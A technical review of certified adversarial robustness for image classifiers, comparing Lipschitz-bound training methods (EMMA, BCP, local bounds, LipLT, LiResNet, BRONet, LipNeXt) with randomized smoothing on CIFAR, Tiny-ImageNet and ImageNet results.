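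GloRo's extra logit depends on one competing class at a time, which becomes a problem when there are many classes. Pushing that class away can leave another as the closest competitor, and the next update may undo the progress. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, measured how often the class with the second-highest logit changed between consecutive passes through the data. During the first 100 passes, it changed for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet and about 10% on CIFAR-10.

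Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), acts on all the rivals at once. For a correct class y and a rival i, let Kᵧᵢ be the Lipschitz bound of the difference between their logits. The radius currently certified against that rival is

κᵢ = (fᵧ − fᵢ) / Kᵧᵢ.

EMMA limits κᵢ to the range from 0 to ε, multiplies the result by Kᵧᵢ, adds the product to the rival's logit, and then computes cross-entropy. Its effect depends on how well the network is doing against each rival:

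- If the rival is ahead of the correct class, κᵢ is negative and EMMA adds nothing, as in ordinary training.
- If the rival is behind but the certified radius is below ε, EMMA raises its logit to an exact tie with the correct one.
- If the certified radius is at least ε, EMMA adds the full ε · Kᵧᵢ, and the correct class still wins or ties.

In the three-class example with ε = 1 and class 1 correct, adding the full amount would give logits of 4, 4.5 and 5. GloRo would keep the original logits of 4, 2.5 and 2 and add a fourth of 5, which comes from class 3 alone. EMMA gives 4, 4 and 4, so the loss penalizes both rivals equally. Because of the cap, training also targets a radius only slightly beyond what the network can currently certify. Hu and colleagues treat the capped radius as a fixed number when they compute gradients, so training still adjusts both the logits and the constant.

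The loss also determines how much each image influences training. An earlier loss, certificate regularization, subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from cross-entropy, where M is the margin of the correct class and γ is a fixed weight. The extra term has no effect on misclassified images. Once the margin is positive, the term's gradient with respect to M has constant size γ, however large the margin becomes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* criticizes certificate regularization for this jump in the gradient and for letting the extra term dominate training.

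The paper also proves that families of networks with lower Rademacher complexity, meaning they are less able to fit random labels, have a higher minimum average margin loss. This result is compatible with Béthune and colleagues' result that 1-Lipschitz networks can have any decision boundary, because fixing the Lipschitz constant limits the size of the margins but not the boundary's shape.

A network that cannot give every image a large margin should not use its capacity to give a few images very large ones. The paper's logit annealing loss puts less weight on increasing margins that are already large, which leaves more capacity for the other images. This suits certified accuracy, which counts an image certified at ten times the test radius the same as one that barely passes.

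## What a local bound adds during training

On CIFAR-10, GloRo's certified accuracy is about 11 percentage points below its accuracy under attack, and a local bound might recover some of that difference. It might also change what the network learns, because a loss computed from a tighter bound restricts the weights less. Researchers who put a local bound into the training loss gained about two to three points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they also changed several other things.

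### A ball and a box

Lee, Lee and Park introduced box constraint propagation (BCP) in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020). They considered local Lipschitz constants too slow to compute during training for medium-sized networks, so they combined a ball from the global bound with a box that depends on the input. Each encloses the values a layer can take when the input moves by up to ε.

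The ball's radius at each layer, ρ, is ε times the product of the spectral norms so far. The box gives every neuron its own range. BCP computes one range by interval arithmetic on the previous layer's box and another from the ball, since a neuron with weight vector w can move by at most ‖w‖ρ, and keeps their overlap. (The published formula has the maximum and minimum exchanged, which would produce a box covering both ranges.) If a ReLU stays inactive over its whole range, the box has zero width in that direction, while the ball still allows a change of up to ρ.

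At the last hidden layer, BCP searches for the point in both the ball and the box where the correct class's lead over a rival is smallest. It starts from the point in the ball with the smallest lead and moves every coordinate that lies outside the box to the box's edge. It then scales the remaining coordinates outward from the ball's center until the point is back on the ball's surface, and repeats both steps until every coordinate is within the box.

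Suppose this layer has two neurons, the ball has radius 1, and the two classes' weights differ by (3, 4). With the ball alone, the lead can fall by up to 5, when the neurons fall by 0.6 and 0.8. Now suppose the box lets the first neuron fall by 1 but the second by only 0.28. BCP sets the second fall to 0.28 and raises the first to 0.96, so the lead can fall by up to 3 · 0.96 + 4 · 0.28 = 4. With the box alone, it could fall by up to 4.12.

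In networks trained with BCP, the box reduced the possible fall in the lead by an average of 55% on MNIST, 46% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on Tiny-ImageNet. Its effect on certified accuracy is harder to isolate. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used 6C2F, a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Certified accuracy was 13 points higher with BCP than with Lipschitz-margin training, which uses only the ball. But GloRo nearly closed that gap using ReLU and no box, so differences in training could explain most of it.

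### Deleting neurons that stay constant

The spectral norms in BCP are still global. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, made the norms themselves depend on the input. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a box around each layer's values, as in BCP.
2. Find the ReLUs whose inputs cannot rise above zero anywhere in the box. Their outputs stay at zero.
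3. Delete each such neuron's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it.
4. Compute the spectral norms of the reduced matrices and multiply them.

A constant neuron passes on no change, so the deleted weights cannot affect how the output varies inside the ball. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never larger than the layer-wise bound. In the one-dimensional example from the background section, the third ReLU is constant on the ball of radius 2. The remaining weights are (1, −1) in both layers, so the bound is √2 · √2 = 2, the same as Fast-Lip's.

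Huang and colleagues also changed the activation so that more neurons would stay constant. They capped each ReLU at a learned threshold θ, which makes its output constant whenever its input stays above θ. An ordinary MaxMin pair has no constant region, so they put an upper limit on its maximum and a lower limit on its minimum.

They also proposed a sparsity loss. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, it adds max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l), which pushes the range below zero or above the cap θ. They set its weight to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy was 19.9% without the loss, 20.7% with a weight of 0.01, and 19.8% with a weight of 0.1.

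The method does not use ReLUs that are always active. Such a neuron is linear, so one could merge the matrices on either side of it. Huang and colleagues derived the resulting bound but rejected it because it is a sum of several terms and can exceed the layer-wise bound.

### A three-layer example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network whose first two weight matrices are both diagonal, with entries 3, 2 and 1. The output layer has weights (1, 1, 1), and each ReLU has a cap of 1. The layer-wise bound is 3 · 3 · √3 = 9√3, or about 15.6. For the input (1, −1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the neurons have these ranges:

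| Neuron | After first matrix | After first capped ReLU | After second matrix | After second capped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third neuron varies. After the deletions, each matrix has a single entry of 1, so the local bound is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. This bound is exact because the output near this input is 1 + ReLU(x₃).

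Without the cap, the first neuron would vary too, and the local bound would rise to about 12.7, the product of the reduced matrices' norms (3, 3 and √2). The capped network's true global constant is √(9² + 4² + 1²), or about 9.9, so most of the improvement comes from locality and not from correcting a loose global bound.

Trained networks benefit much less from local bounds. For Huang and colleagues' 6C2F network on CIFAR-10, the global bound was 7.89 and the average local bound was 6.68, or 15% lower.

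### Results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues combined their bound with the losses from GloRo and BCP. The table gives their results for 6C2F at the usual radius of 36/255, as percentages of test images. "Cayley" is a network whose orthogonal layers are built with the Cayley transform.

| Activation | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | GloRo | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
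| ReLU | Local bound, GloRo loss | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| ReLU | BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| ReLU | Local bound, BCP loss | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| MaxMin | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| MaxMin | Cayley | 75.3 | 67.7 | 59.2 |
| MaxMin | Local bound, BCP loss | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

The local versions did better on all three measures. Their figures are the best of three runs, but this makes little difference for the ReLU network trained with the BCP loss, whose average certified accuracy was 54.0%. The gains were smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, from 20.0% with BCP and ReLU to 20.7%, and from 22.4% with GloRo and MaxMin to 23.4%. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the local bound raised certified accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8% with the GloRo loss, but only from 47.9% to 48.7% with the BCP loss.

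### Separating the bound from the activation and the loss

The activation had the largest effect. With the local bound and the BCP loss, replacing the capped ReLU with the capped MaxMin added 6.4 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss mattered about as much as the bound. For ReLU networks trained with the local bound, the BCP loss gave 3 points more certified accuracy than the GloRo loss but 5.7 points less ordinary accuracy.

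Comparing a local method with its global counterpart in the table does not isolate the effect of the bound. Huang and colleagues capped the activations but never tested the caps separately. They also trained for 800 epochs, while BCP's recipe uses 200. Their GloRo variant keeps the box from BCP, which the original GloRo lacks. The variant's lead over GloRo also depends on which GloRo loss is used. With ReLU, the better loss reaches 51.0%, only 0.3 points below the local variant, though the local variant has much higher ordinary accuracy. For MaxMin, the table has no BCP network with global norms, so the 2.3-point gain over GloRo combines the effects of the loss, the box, the caps and the local norms.

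Two comparisons are much better controlled, because they apply different bounds to the same trained network. On a network trained with BCP but without the local bound, the local bound raised certified accuracy by 0.5 points, from 51.3% to 51.8%. On the ReLU network trained with the local bound and the BCP loss, certified accuracy was 51.0% with the global bound and 54.3% with the local bound, a gain of 3.3 points. The second comparison somewhat favors the local bound, because training had reduced a loss based on that bound and not on the global one.

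The measured constants fit this pattern. In the BCP network, the average local bound was only 2% below the global bound, compared with 15% in the locally trained network. Yet the locally trained network had more varying neurons than the BCP network. Huang and colleagues conclude that training removes the rows and columns that contribute most to the constant and leaves the others to improve accuracy.

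Without such training, a local bound of this kind is far too large. Huang and colleagues computed theirs for a CIFAR-10 network that was trained on attacked images and classified 70.8% of images correctly under attack. The local bound was about 18,500, compared with about 22,700 for the global bound, and the certified accuracy was zero. Training with BCP reduced both bounds to about 11.

### The cost of a bound for every input

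Computing the local bound requires new spectral norms for every image, because each image has its own set of constant neurons. For one fully connected layer of 6C2F, the power method took an average of 137 iterations per image to converge.

During training, two iterations are enough if the program stores the final vector for each image and layer and starts from it in the next pass. Starting from random vectors saves memory but needs more iterations. Networks trained this way reached a certified accuracy of 0.5% with two iterations and 51.6% with ten. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 6.5 seconds with GloRo, 26 with BCP and 70 with the local bound.

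At test time, most images do not need the local bound. The certifier can first accept every image that the global bound certifies and discard every image that the network misclassifies with or without an attack. For the ReLU network with the BCP loss, the global bound certified 51.0% of images, and the network misclassified another 35.2% with or without an attack. Only the remaining 13.8% required local norms, and the local bound certified about a quarter of those.

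Huang and colleagues report that their local method took seven minutes to certify the CIFAR-10 test set. They compared it with a complete verifier applied to a network trained adversarially, with a penalty to keep its ReLUs from switching. The verifier took about 150 hours on a GPU and certified 51.1% of images, while the local method certified 53.5% with the same architecture.

### Tightening the global bound instead

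A bound can also become tighter without becoming local. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, introduced LipLT, which uses the fact that a ReLU never decreases. They split the activation into a linear part and a remainder:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The linear part lets them multiply neighbouring weight matrices before taking a norm, so opposing weights can cancel. The remainder has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁, the resulting bound is

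½ · ‖W₁W₀‖ + ½ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖,

which is never larger than the layer-wise bound. In the one-dimensional example, W₁W₀ is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 and the layer-wise bound is 9, so LipLT gives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6. The true constant is 4. For the ReLU network that computes the absolute value, W₁W₀ is zero and LipLT gives 1, which is exact, while the layer-wise bound is 2.

For deeper networks, the method bounds the norms of products of several consecutive matrices. The number of these norms grows with the square of the depth, but a GPU can compute many of them in parallel, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues also compute a separate constant for the difference between each pair of logits. Their loss is cross-entropy plus a term that rewards a larger certified radius on correctly classified images, up to a cut-off.

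One of their experiments changes only the bound. On CIFAR-10 with ReLU and the same loss, training with the layer-wise bound gave 54.7% certified accuracy and 62.3% ordinary accuracy. Training with LipLT raised these to 64.2% and 74.8%. The 9.5-point gain in certified accuracy is about three times what the local bound added to Huang and colleagues' ReLU network, even though LipLT and the layer-wise bound are both global. However, the gain was measured with a single random seed, and the results are sensitive to the weight of the radius term. With LipLT, reducing that weight to a third of the chosen value lowered certified accuracy to zero.

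The experiment also shows that a bound's looseness after training can be a misleading measure of how much a better bound would help. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained a network with the layer-wise bound, that bound ended up close to the LipLT bound for the same network. Training had made the crude bound fairly tight, but it had also made the network less accurate. A better bound helped mainly by allowing the network to learn a different function.

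The 64.2% is also higher than the local MaxMin network's 60.7%, but that comparison is less exact because the two papers list different layers for the network they both call 6C2F. LipLT's advantage does not extend to every dataset. On MNIST, its 63.4% is 7.6 points above the best local result but only 0.6 points above the 62.8% that GloRo had reached with MaxMin. On Tiny-ImageNet, LipLT certified only 18.0%, compared with 23.4% for the local method. The dataset's 200 classes give almost 20,000 pairs of logits, so Fazlyab and colleagues used a cruder bound for the last layer.

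LipLT requires an activation that acts on each neuron separately, which excludes MaxMin. Fazlyab and colleagues list the use of one global constant for all inputs as a limitation and leave a local version to future work. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also seeks tighter global control, but by rewriting the condition behind LipSDP, the semidefinite method, in a convex form that an optimizer can enforce during training.

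### Changing the loss and keeping the layer-wise bound

In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) obtained gains similar to those from a local bound by changing only the loss. They argue that losses such as GloRo's push the Lipschitz constant so low that the decision boundary becomes too smooth to fit the data. A small constant also keeps the logits small, the problem that Béthune and colleagues addressed with the temperature.

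Their calibrated loss divides the scores by the Lipschitz bound K, which expresses them as distances in the input space. For two classes, it then scales these distances so that the predicted probability rises from p to 1 − p (from 1% to 99% when p = 0.01) between a distance of ε on one side of the boundary and ε on the other. This scale acts as a temperature determined by ε and p. The loss also shifts the scores by ε against the correct class, as a safety margin. A larger p makes the transition more gradual and allows more images inside the margin. The value of K no longer matters, because the loss divides it out.

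Compared with their own reimplementation of GloRo on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the calibrated loss raised certified accuracy from 59.6% to 61.4%, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. On 6C2F, it averaged 61.3% over nine runs, while the local method's best of three runs was 60.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reached 25.9% certified accuracy and 39.8% ordinary accuracy, compared with 23.4% and 36.9% for Huang and colleagues' method on the same architecture.

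Training with a better loss and the layer-wise bound therefore matched the local method on CIFAR-10 and outperformed it on Tiny-ImageNet. Losch and colleagues did not combine their loss with a local bound, so using both might work better than using either alone.

### Why orthogonal layers leave little to gain

The local bound's advantage depends on how much deleting rows and columns reduces the spectral norms, and in an orthogonal layer it often does not reduce the norm at all. Suppose the certifier deletes r rows and c columns from the layer's n × n matrix. If r + c is less than n, there is a nonzero input whose entries for the deleted columns are zero and whose output is zero in the deleted rows, because these are fewer than n linear conditions. The full matrix preserves this input's length, so the reduced matrix does too, and its norm is still 1.

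The bound for a square orthogonal layer can improve only if at least half of its input and output neurons, taken together, are constant. Huang and colleagues report that their method could remove more than 45% of rows and columns, but removing exactly 45% of each from a square orthogonal matrix would leave its norm unchanged. Making more neurons constant would require more capping, and a capped neuron blocks the gradient. This conflicts with the reason engineers choose orthogonal layers and MaxMin, which is to preserve the gradient's length.

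## Results from larger networks, 2023 to 2026

Most of the networks compared so far have a few million parameters and classify images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. In a larger network, the layer-wise bound could become useless again because small overestimates multiply across layers. Four systems published between 2023 and 2026 tested this, all certifying with one global constant. Together they raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 65% to 81.7% and produced the first deterministic certificates for the full ImageNet benchmark.

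The first is LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues introduced together with the EMMA loss. Hu, Leino and colleagues enlarged it into CHORD LiResNet in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023). BRONet followed in 2025 and LipNeXt in 2026. The table gives each network's best certified accuracy, in percent, at a radius of 36/255. "Generated images" are training images from a diffusion model.

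| System | Parameters, in millions | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 49 (ImageNet: 86) | no | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet | 49 | yes | 70.1 | 41.5 | 33.6 | – |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 | no | 69.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 | yes | 78.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 68 to 86 | no | 70.6 | 40.2 | 29.0 | 37.6 |
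| BRONet | 68 to 86 | yes | 78.3 | 49.1 | – | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 256 (ImageNet: 2,000) | no | 73.2 | 44.1 | 35.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 81.7 | 55.2 | – | – |

### LiResNet: a tighter bound for skip connections

The usual Lipschitz bound for a block with a skip connection is 1 + K, where K is the constant of the block without the skip. The true constant reaches this bound only when the block's output, before the skip is added, changes in the same direction as its input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If the two changes are exactly perpendicular and K = 1, the true factor is √2 instead of 2. Over 12 such blocks, the bound would be 4,096 and the true factor 64.

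LiResNet uses linear residual blocks that compute x + Conv(x), each followed by a MaxMin activation. The sum is itself a convolution, with 1 added at the kernel's centre from each channel to itself, so the power method can estimate its spectral norm directly. If Conv(x) = −x/2, for example, adding the norms of the two branches gives a bound of 1.5, while the norm of the sum is 0.5. A linear block can represent only what a plain convolution can, but the skip connection helps the gradient reach the early layers during training.

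Hu and colleagues trained three designs on CIFAR-10 with the same loss and 6, 12 or 18 blocks. Plain convolutional networks certified 64.0% of images with 6 blocks and 59.2% with 12, and failed to train with 18. Conventional residual networks stayed at about 60% at every depth. LiResNet, the third design, improved slightly with depth, certifying 65.5% with 6 blocks, 66.3% with 12 and 66.6% with 18.

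On ImageNet, LiResNet classified 45.6% of images correctly and certified 35.0%. Running the certification check on all 50,000 validation images took under a minute. No ImageNet result from a local method is available for comparison. Hu and colleagues could not train Huang and colleagues' local method to convergence on ImageNet because it needed too much time and memory. Networks with orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit in memory either.

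### Dense layers and generated images

CHORD LiResNet adds eight dense layers of 2,048 units near the end of the network. When the training data included generated images, plain dense layers raised certified accuracy by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Layers that mix distant positions, as attention does, added at most 0.3 points. Making the dense layers orthogonal added another 2.2 and 2.9 points, respectively.

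Hu and colleagues orthogonalize a matrix V with the Cholesky decomposition VVᵀ = LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. The weight matrix is W = L⁻¹V, so WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 32 seconds with this method and 38 with the Cayley transform.

The last gain, 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100, came from better use of generated images. Hu and colleagues switched to a better image generator, discarded the 20% of images that a separate classifier labelled with the least confidence, and trained on three generated images for every real one. That classifier was trained on 940 million photographs from outside the benchmarks, so these results depend indirectly on that extra data.

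Without generated images, the same network certified only 69.2% on CIFAR-10. With generated images alone it certified 75.4%, and with the mixture 78.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier on average, which leaves the network more capacity for learning a robust boundary. A simpler explanation is that the generated images far outnumber the 50,000 real ones, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

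### BRONet: orthogonal layers from reflections

BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds each orthogonal matrix as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span. W subtracts twice this projection from the vector, which reverses that part and leaves the rest unchanged, so the length stays the same. For example, with the single column V = (1, −1), W swaps two numbers. For convolutions, the layer applies the formula at each frequency, as the Cayley layer does. V can have half as many columns as rows, which makes VᵀV, the matrix to invert, smaller, and the formula needs no iterative approximation. A single layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because all eigenvalues of W are 1 or −1.

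The choice of layer mattered less than the data. In one network trained with generated images, seven kinds of convolutional layer gave certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 47.4% and 49.1% on CIFAR-100. BRONet's layer did best on both, but some of the others needed so much memory that they were limited to two or six layers, compared with twelve for BRONet's.

On ImageNet, the new loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%, a different pooling step raised it to 37.1%, and the new layer raised it to 37.6%. Two million generated images then added 3.1 points, more than the three design changes together.

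### LipNeXt: training on the orthogonal manifold

LipNeXt has up to 2 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the earlier systems. Hu and colleagues made this size feasible by removing both the convolutions and the maps that keep weights orthogonal.

Every weight matrix X starts orthogonal. Each training step multiplies it by exp(A), where A is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient, so X stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but large networks need small learning rates, so A is usually small and the first terms of I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … are enough. The optimizer stops at the A² term if the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, at the A³ term if it is below 0.25, and at the A⁴ term if it is below 1. Otherwise it computes the exponential in full.

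Cutting off the series leaves a small error. If the series stops at A², a step with a norm of 0.05 lengthens some vectors by up to about two parts in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so the optimizer replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data. It also uses Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so the optimizer instead returns to the earlier weights and applies half the sum of the recent updates.

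### Shifts in place of convolutions

A network must combine neighbouring positions to recognize shapes. LipNeXt does this by shifting a different sixteenth of the channels one position in each of the four directions and leaving the other three quarters in place. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift, and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so each block can shift a different combination of features.

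Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem about convolutions that act on a single channel and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then only shifts its input and possibly flips the sign.

If a convolution with a single kernel preserves lengths, the kernel can have only one nonzero entry, because a linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles. Two images with one bright pixel each, at different positions, are at right angles. The convolution turns them into two shifted copies of the kernel. If the kernel had several nonzero entries, one could place the pixels so that the first nonzero entry of one copy, in reading order, fell on the last nonzero entry of the other. The copies would overlap nowhere else, so they could not be at right angles.

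This argument holds only for images at least twice as wide and high as the kernel. The published theorem omits this condition, and its proof has a gap. The proof uses only the facts that the squares of the entries add up to 1 and that the entries add up to 1 or −1, but the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both although it is not a shift. On a ring of exactly three pixels, that kernel does preserve length. The theorem also does not cover convolutions that combine channels, which can be orthogonal without being shifts, as BRONet's are.

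LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The default is β = 0.75. With β = 0.5, it can reproduce MaxMin. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives the maximum and the minimum of a and b.

Hu and colleagues changed one part of the 256-million-parameter network at a time. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

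| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| No shifts | 53.6 | 32.0 |
| Shifts in every channel | 67.4 | 39.1 |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping around | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| No learned position signal | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| MaxMin instead of β-Abs | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| Absolute value in every channel | 72.5 | 43.2 |
| No return to the nearest orthogonal matrix | 72.3 | 43.3 |
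| No Lookahead | 72.4 | 43.5 |

Only the shifts make a large difference. Shifting every channel also reduces performance, perhaps because the network then loses information about where a feature was. Each of the other changes reduces performance by about one point or less.

### What the extra parameters bought

With 64 million parameters, slightly fewer than BRONet, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10, 41.3% on CIFAR-100 and 32.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. These figures are 0.6, 1.1 and 3.0 percentage points above BRONet's. Quadrupling the number of parameters added another 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0 points.

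On ImageNet, at a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet is trained with them. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images and LiResNet 14.2%, but the LiResNet in that comparison has only 51 million parameters. LipNeXt's advantage in training speed is clearer. On eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the version with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, partly because LipNeXt works with low-precision arithmetic.

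Hu and colleagues tested how accuracy grows with size by training networks on 400 ImageNet classes and certifying them at a radius of 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the parameters by 16, raised certified accuracy steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters. Extra depth stopped helping at around 64 layers. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers LipNeXt and lists no later system for certified image classification.

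### Why size and data matter together

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for a broad class of models and data. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d values, more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p). About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit takes about nd, which is roughly 154 million for CIFAR-10.

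That number is not a threshold, since the law omits constant factors and assumes noisy labels. Prach and Lampert certified nearly all CIFAR-10 training images with a network of only about 70 million weights. Still, the law suggests that a larger training set needs a larger network.

Enlarging these networks helped more when the training data included generated images. Without generated images, CHORD LiResNet's extra layers improved on LiResNet by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. With generated images from the same kind of generator, the gains were 5.5 and 5.0 points. Enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters without generated images raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR but lowered certified accuracy. With generated images, doubling it to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 79.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100.

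This helps to settle a disagreement about network capacity. The *Recipe* paper attributes low certified accuracy to networks too limited to fit their data, while Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck. Their conclusion concerns the 50,000 real training images, which their networks could fit, but capacity matters again when millions of generated images are added.

Prach and Lampert estimated from subsets of CIFAR-10 that each doubling of the data adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, raising certified accuracy from 62% to 94% would take more than six doublings, or about 4 million labelled photographs. The true number is probably higher, because the gains shrink at high accuracy, as they do on MNIST. Adding generated images continued the trend, but the gains diminished when the network stayed the same size. More computation on the same data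 helped much less.

They offer a tentative explanation for the steady gain per doubling. If the prediction for a test image depends mainly on its few nearest training images, the nth example has a chance proportional to 1/n of being among them, and the sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of n.

### Randomized smoothing as a global Lipschitz bound

The main rival at this scale, randomized smoothing, also relies on a global constant. The noise in the copies that vote on the class is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives a given class, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Brau and colleagues point out that the rescaled score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier. The reasoning has four steps:

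1. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. In relative terms, the probability density falls most at the points farthest back along the direction of δ.
2. For a given p(x), the class therefore loses most votes if it occupies exactly those points, which means everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary normal variable, so this boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)) ahead of x. After the move it is ‖δ‖ closer to the centre of the cloud.
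4. The rescaled score therefore falls by ‖δ‖/σ in the worst case. The same argument in reverse limits how much it can rise.

If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading classes, the difference between their rescaled scores has a constant of at most 2/σ, which gives

certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

In randomized smoothing, the Lipschitz constant is known exactly, but the margin is uncertain because nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ for a deep network. A certifier has to estimate them from the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. The standard procedure uses 100,000 copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Because this takes so much computation, researchers usually test smoothing on 500 to 1,000 ImageNet images.

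Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, we can conclude only that p₁ is above about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A million votes would raise the limit to about 4.35σ. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Making false certificates ten times rarer requires only a third more unanimous votes for the same lower bound on p₁.

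Hu and colleagues compared CHORD LiResNet with smoothing on CIFAR-10 at the same Euclidean radii. The figures are certified accuracies in percent, and a method may use a different network for each radius.

| Radius | CHORD LiResNet | Original smoothing method | Best smoothing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 79.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.2 | 43.0 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 41.7 | 32.0 | 51.9 |
| 1.0 | 35.1 | 22.0 | 39.8 |

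The Lipschitz network beats the original smoothing method at every radius but trails the best one by 5 to 13 points. The best method at the two smaller radii uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying. LipNeXt has probably closed only a little of the gap, since it certifies 68.6% of images at a radius of 0.28, compared with 66.6% for CHORD LiResNet. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that smoothing also certified more images than LiResNet on ImageNet at the same radius.

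### The gap to ordinary accuracy

An ordinary classifier pretrained on the 940 million outside photographs reaches 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on Tiny-ImageNet. LipNeXt's best accuracies on unperturbed images are 92.7%, 63.6% and 45.5%, and its certified accuracies at a radius of 36/255 are 81.7%, 55.2% and 35.0%. The gap between the ordinary classifier's accuracy and LipNeXt's certified accuracy comes mostly from certification on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet most of it is already present on unperturbed images, although the ordinary classifier's pretraining makes that comparison somewhat unfair.

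The architecture itself does not seem to cause the drop in ordinary accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained a network on CIFAR-10 with two values of one parameter in the loss function. The network was 1-Lipschitz, apart from a rescaling of its outputs in the loss function. One value gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and no certificates, while the other gave 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

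### Whether certified radii matter for security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input, and an adversarial image can itself receive one. Certified radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible changes. Attackers can also rotate an image or measure their changes in another norm. If they can see the certified radii, they can use them to narrow their search.

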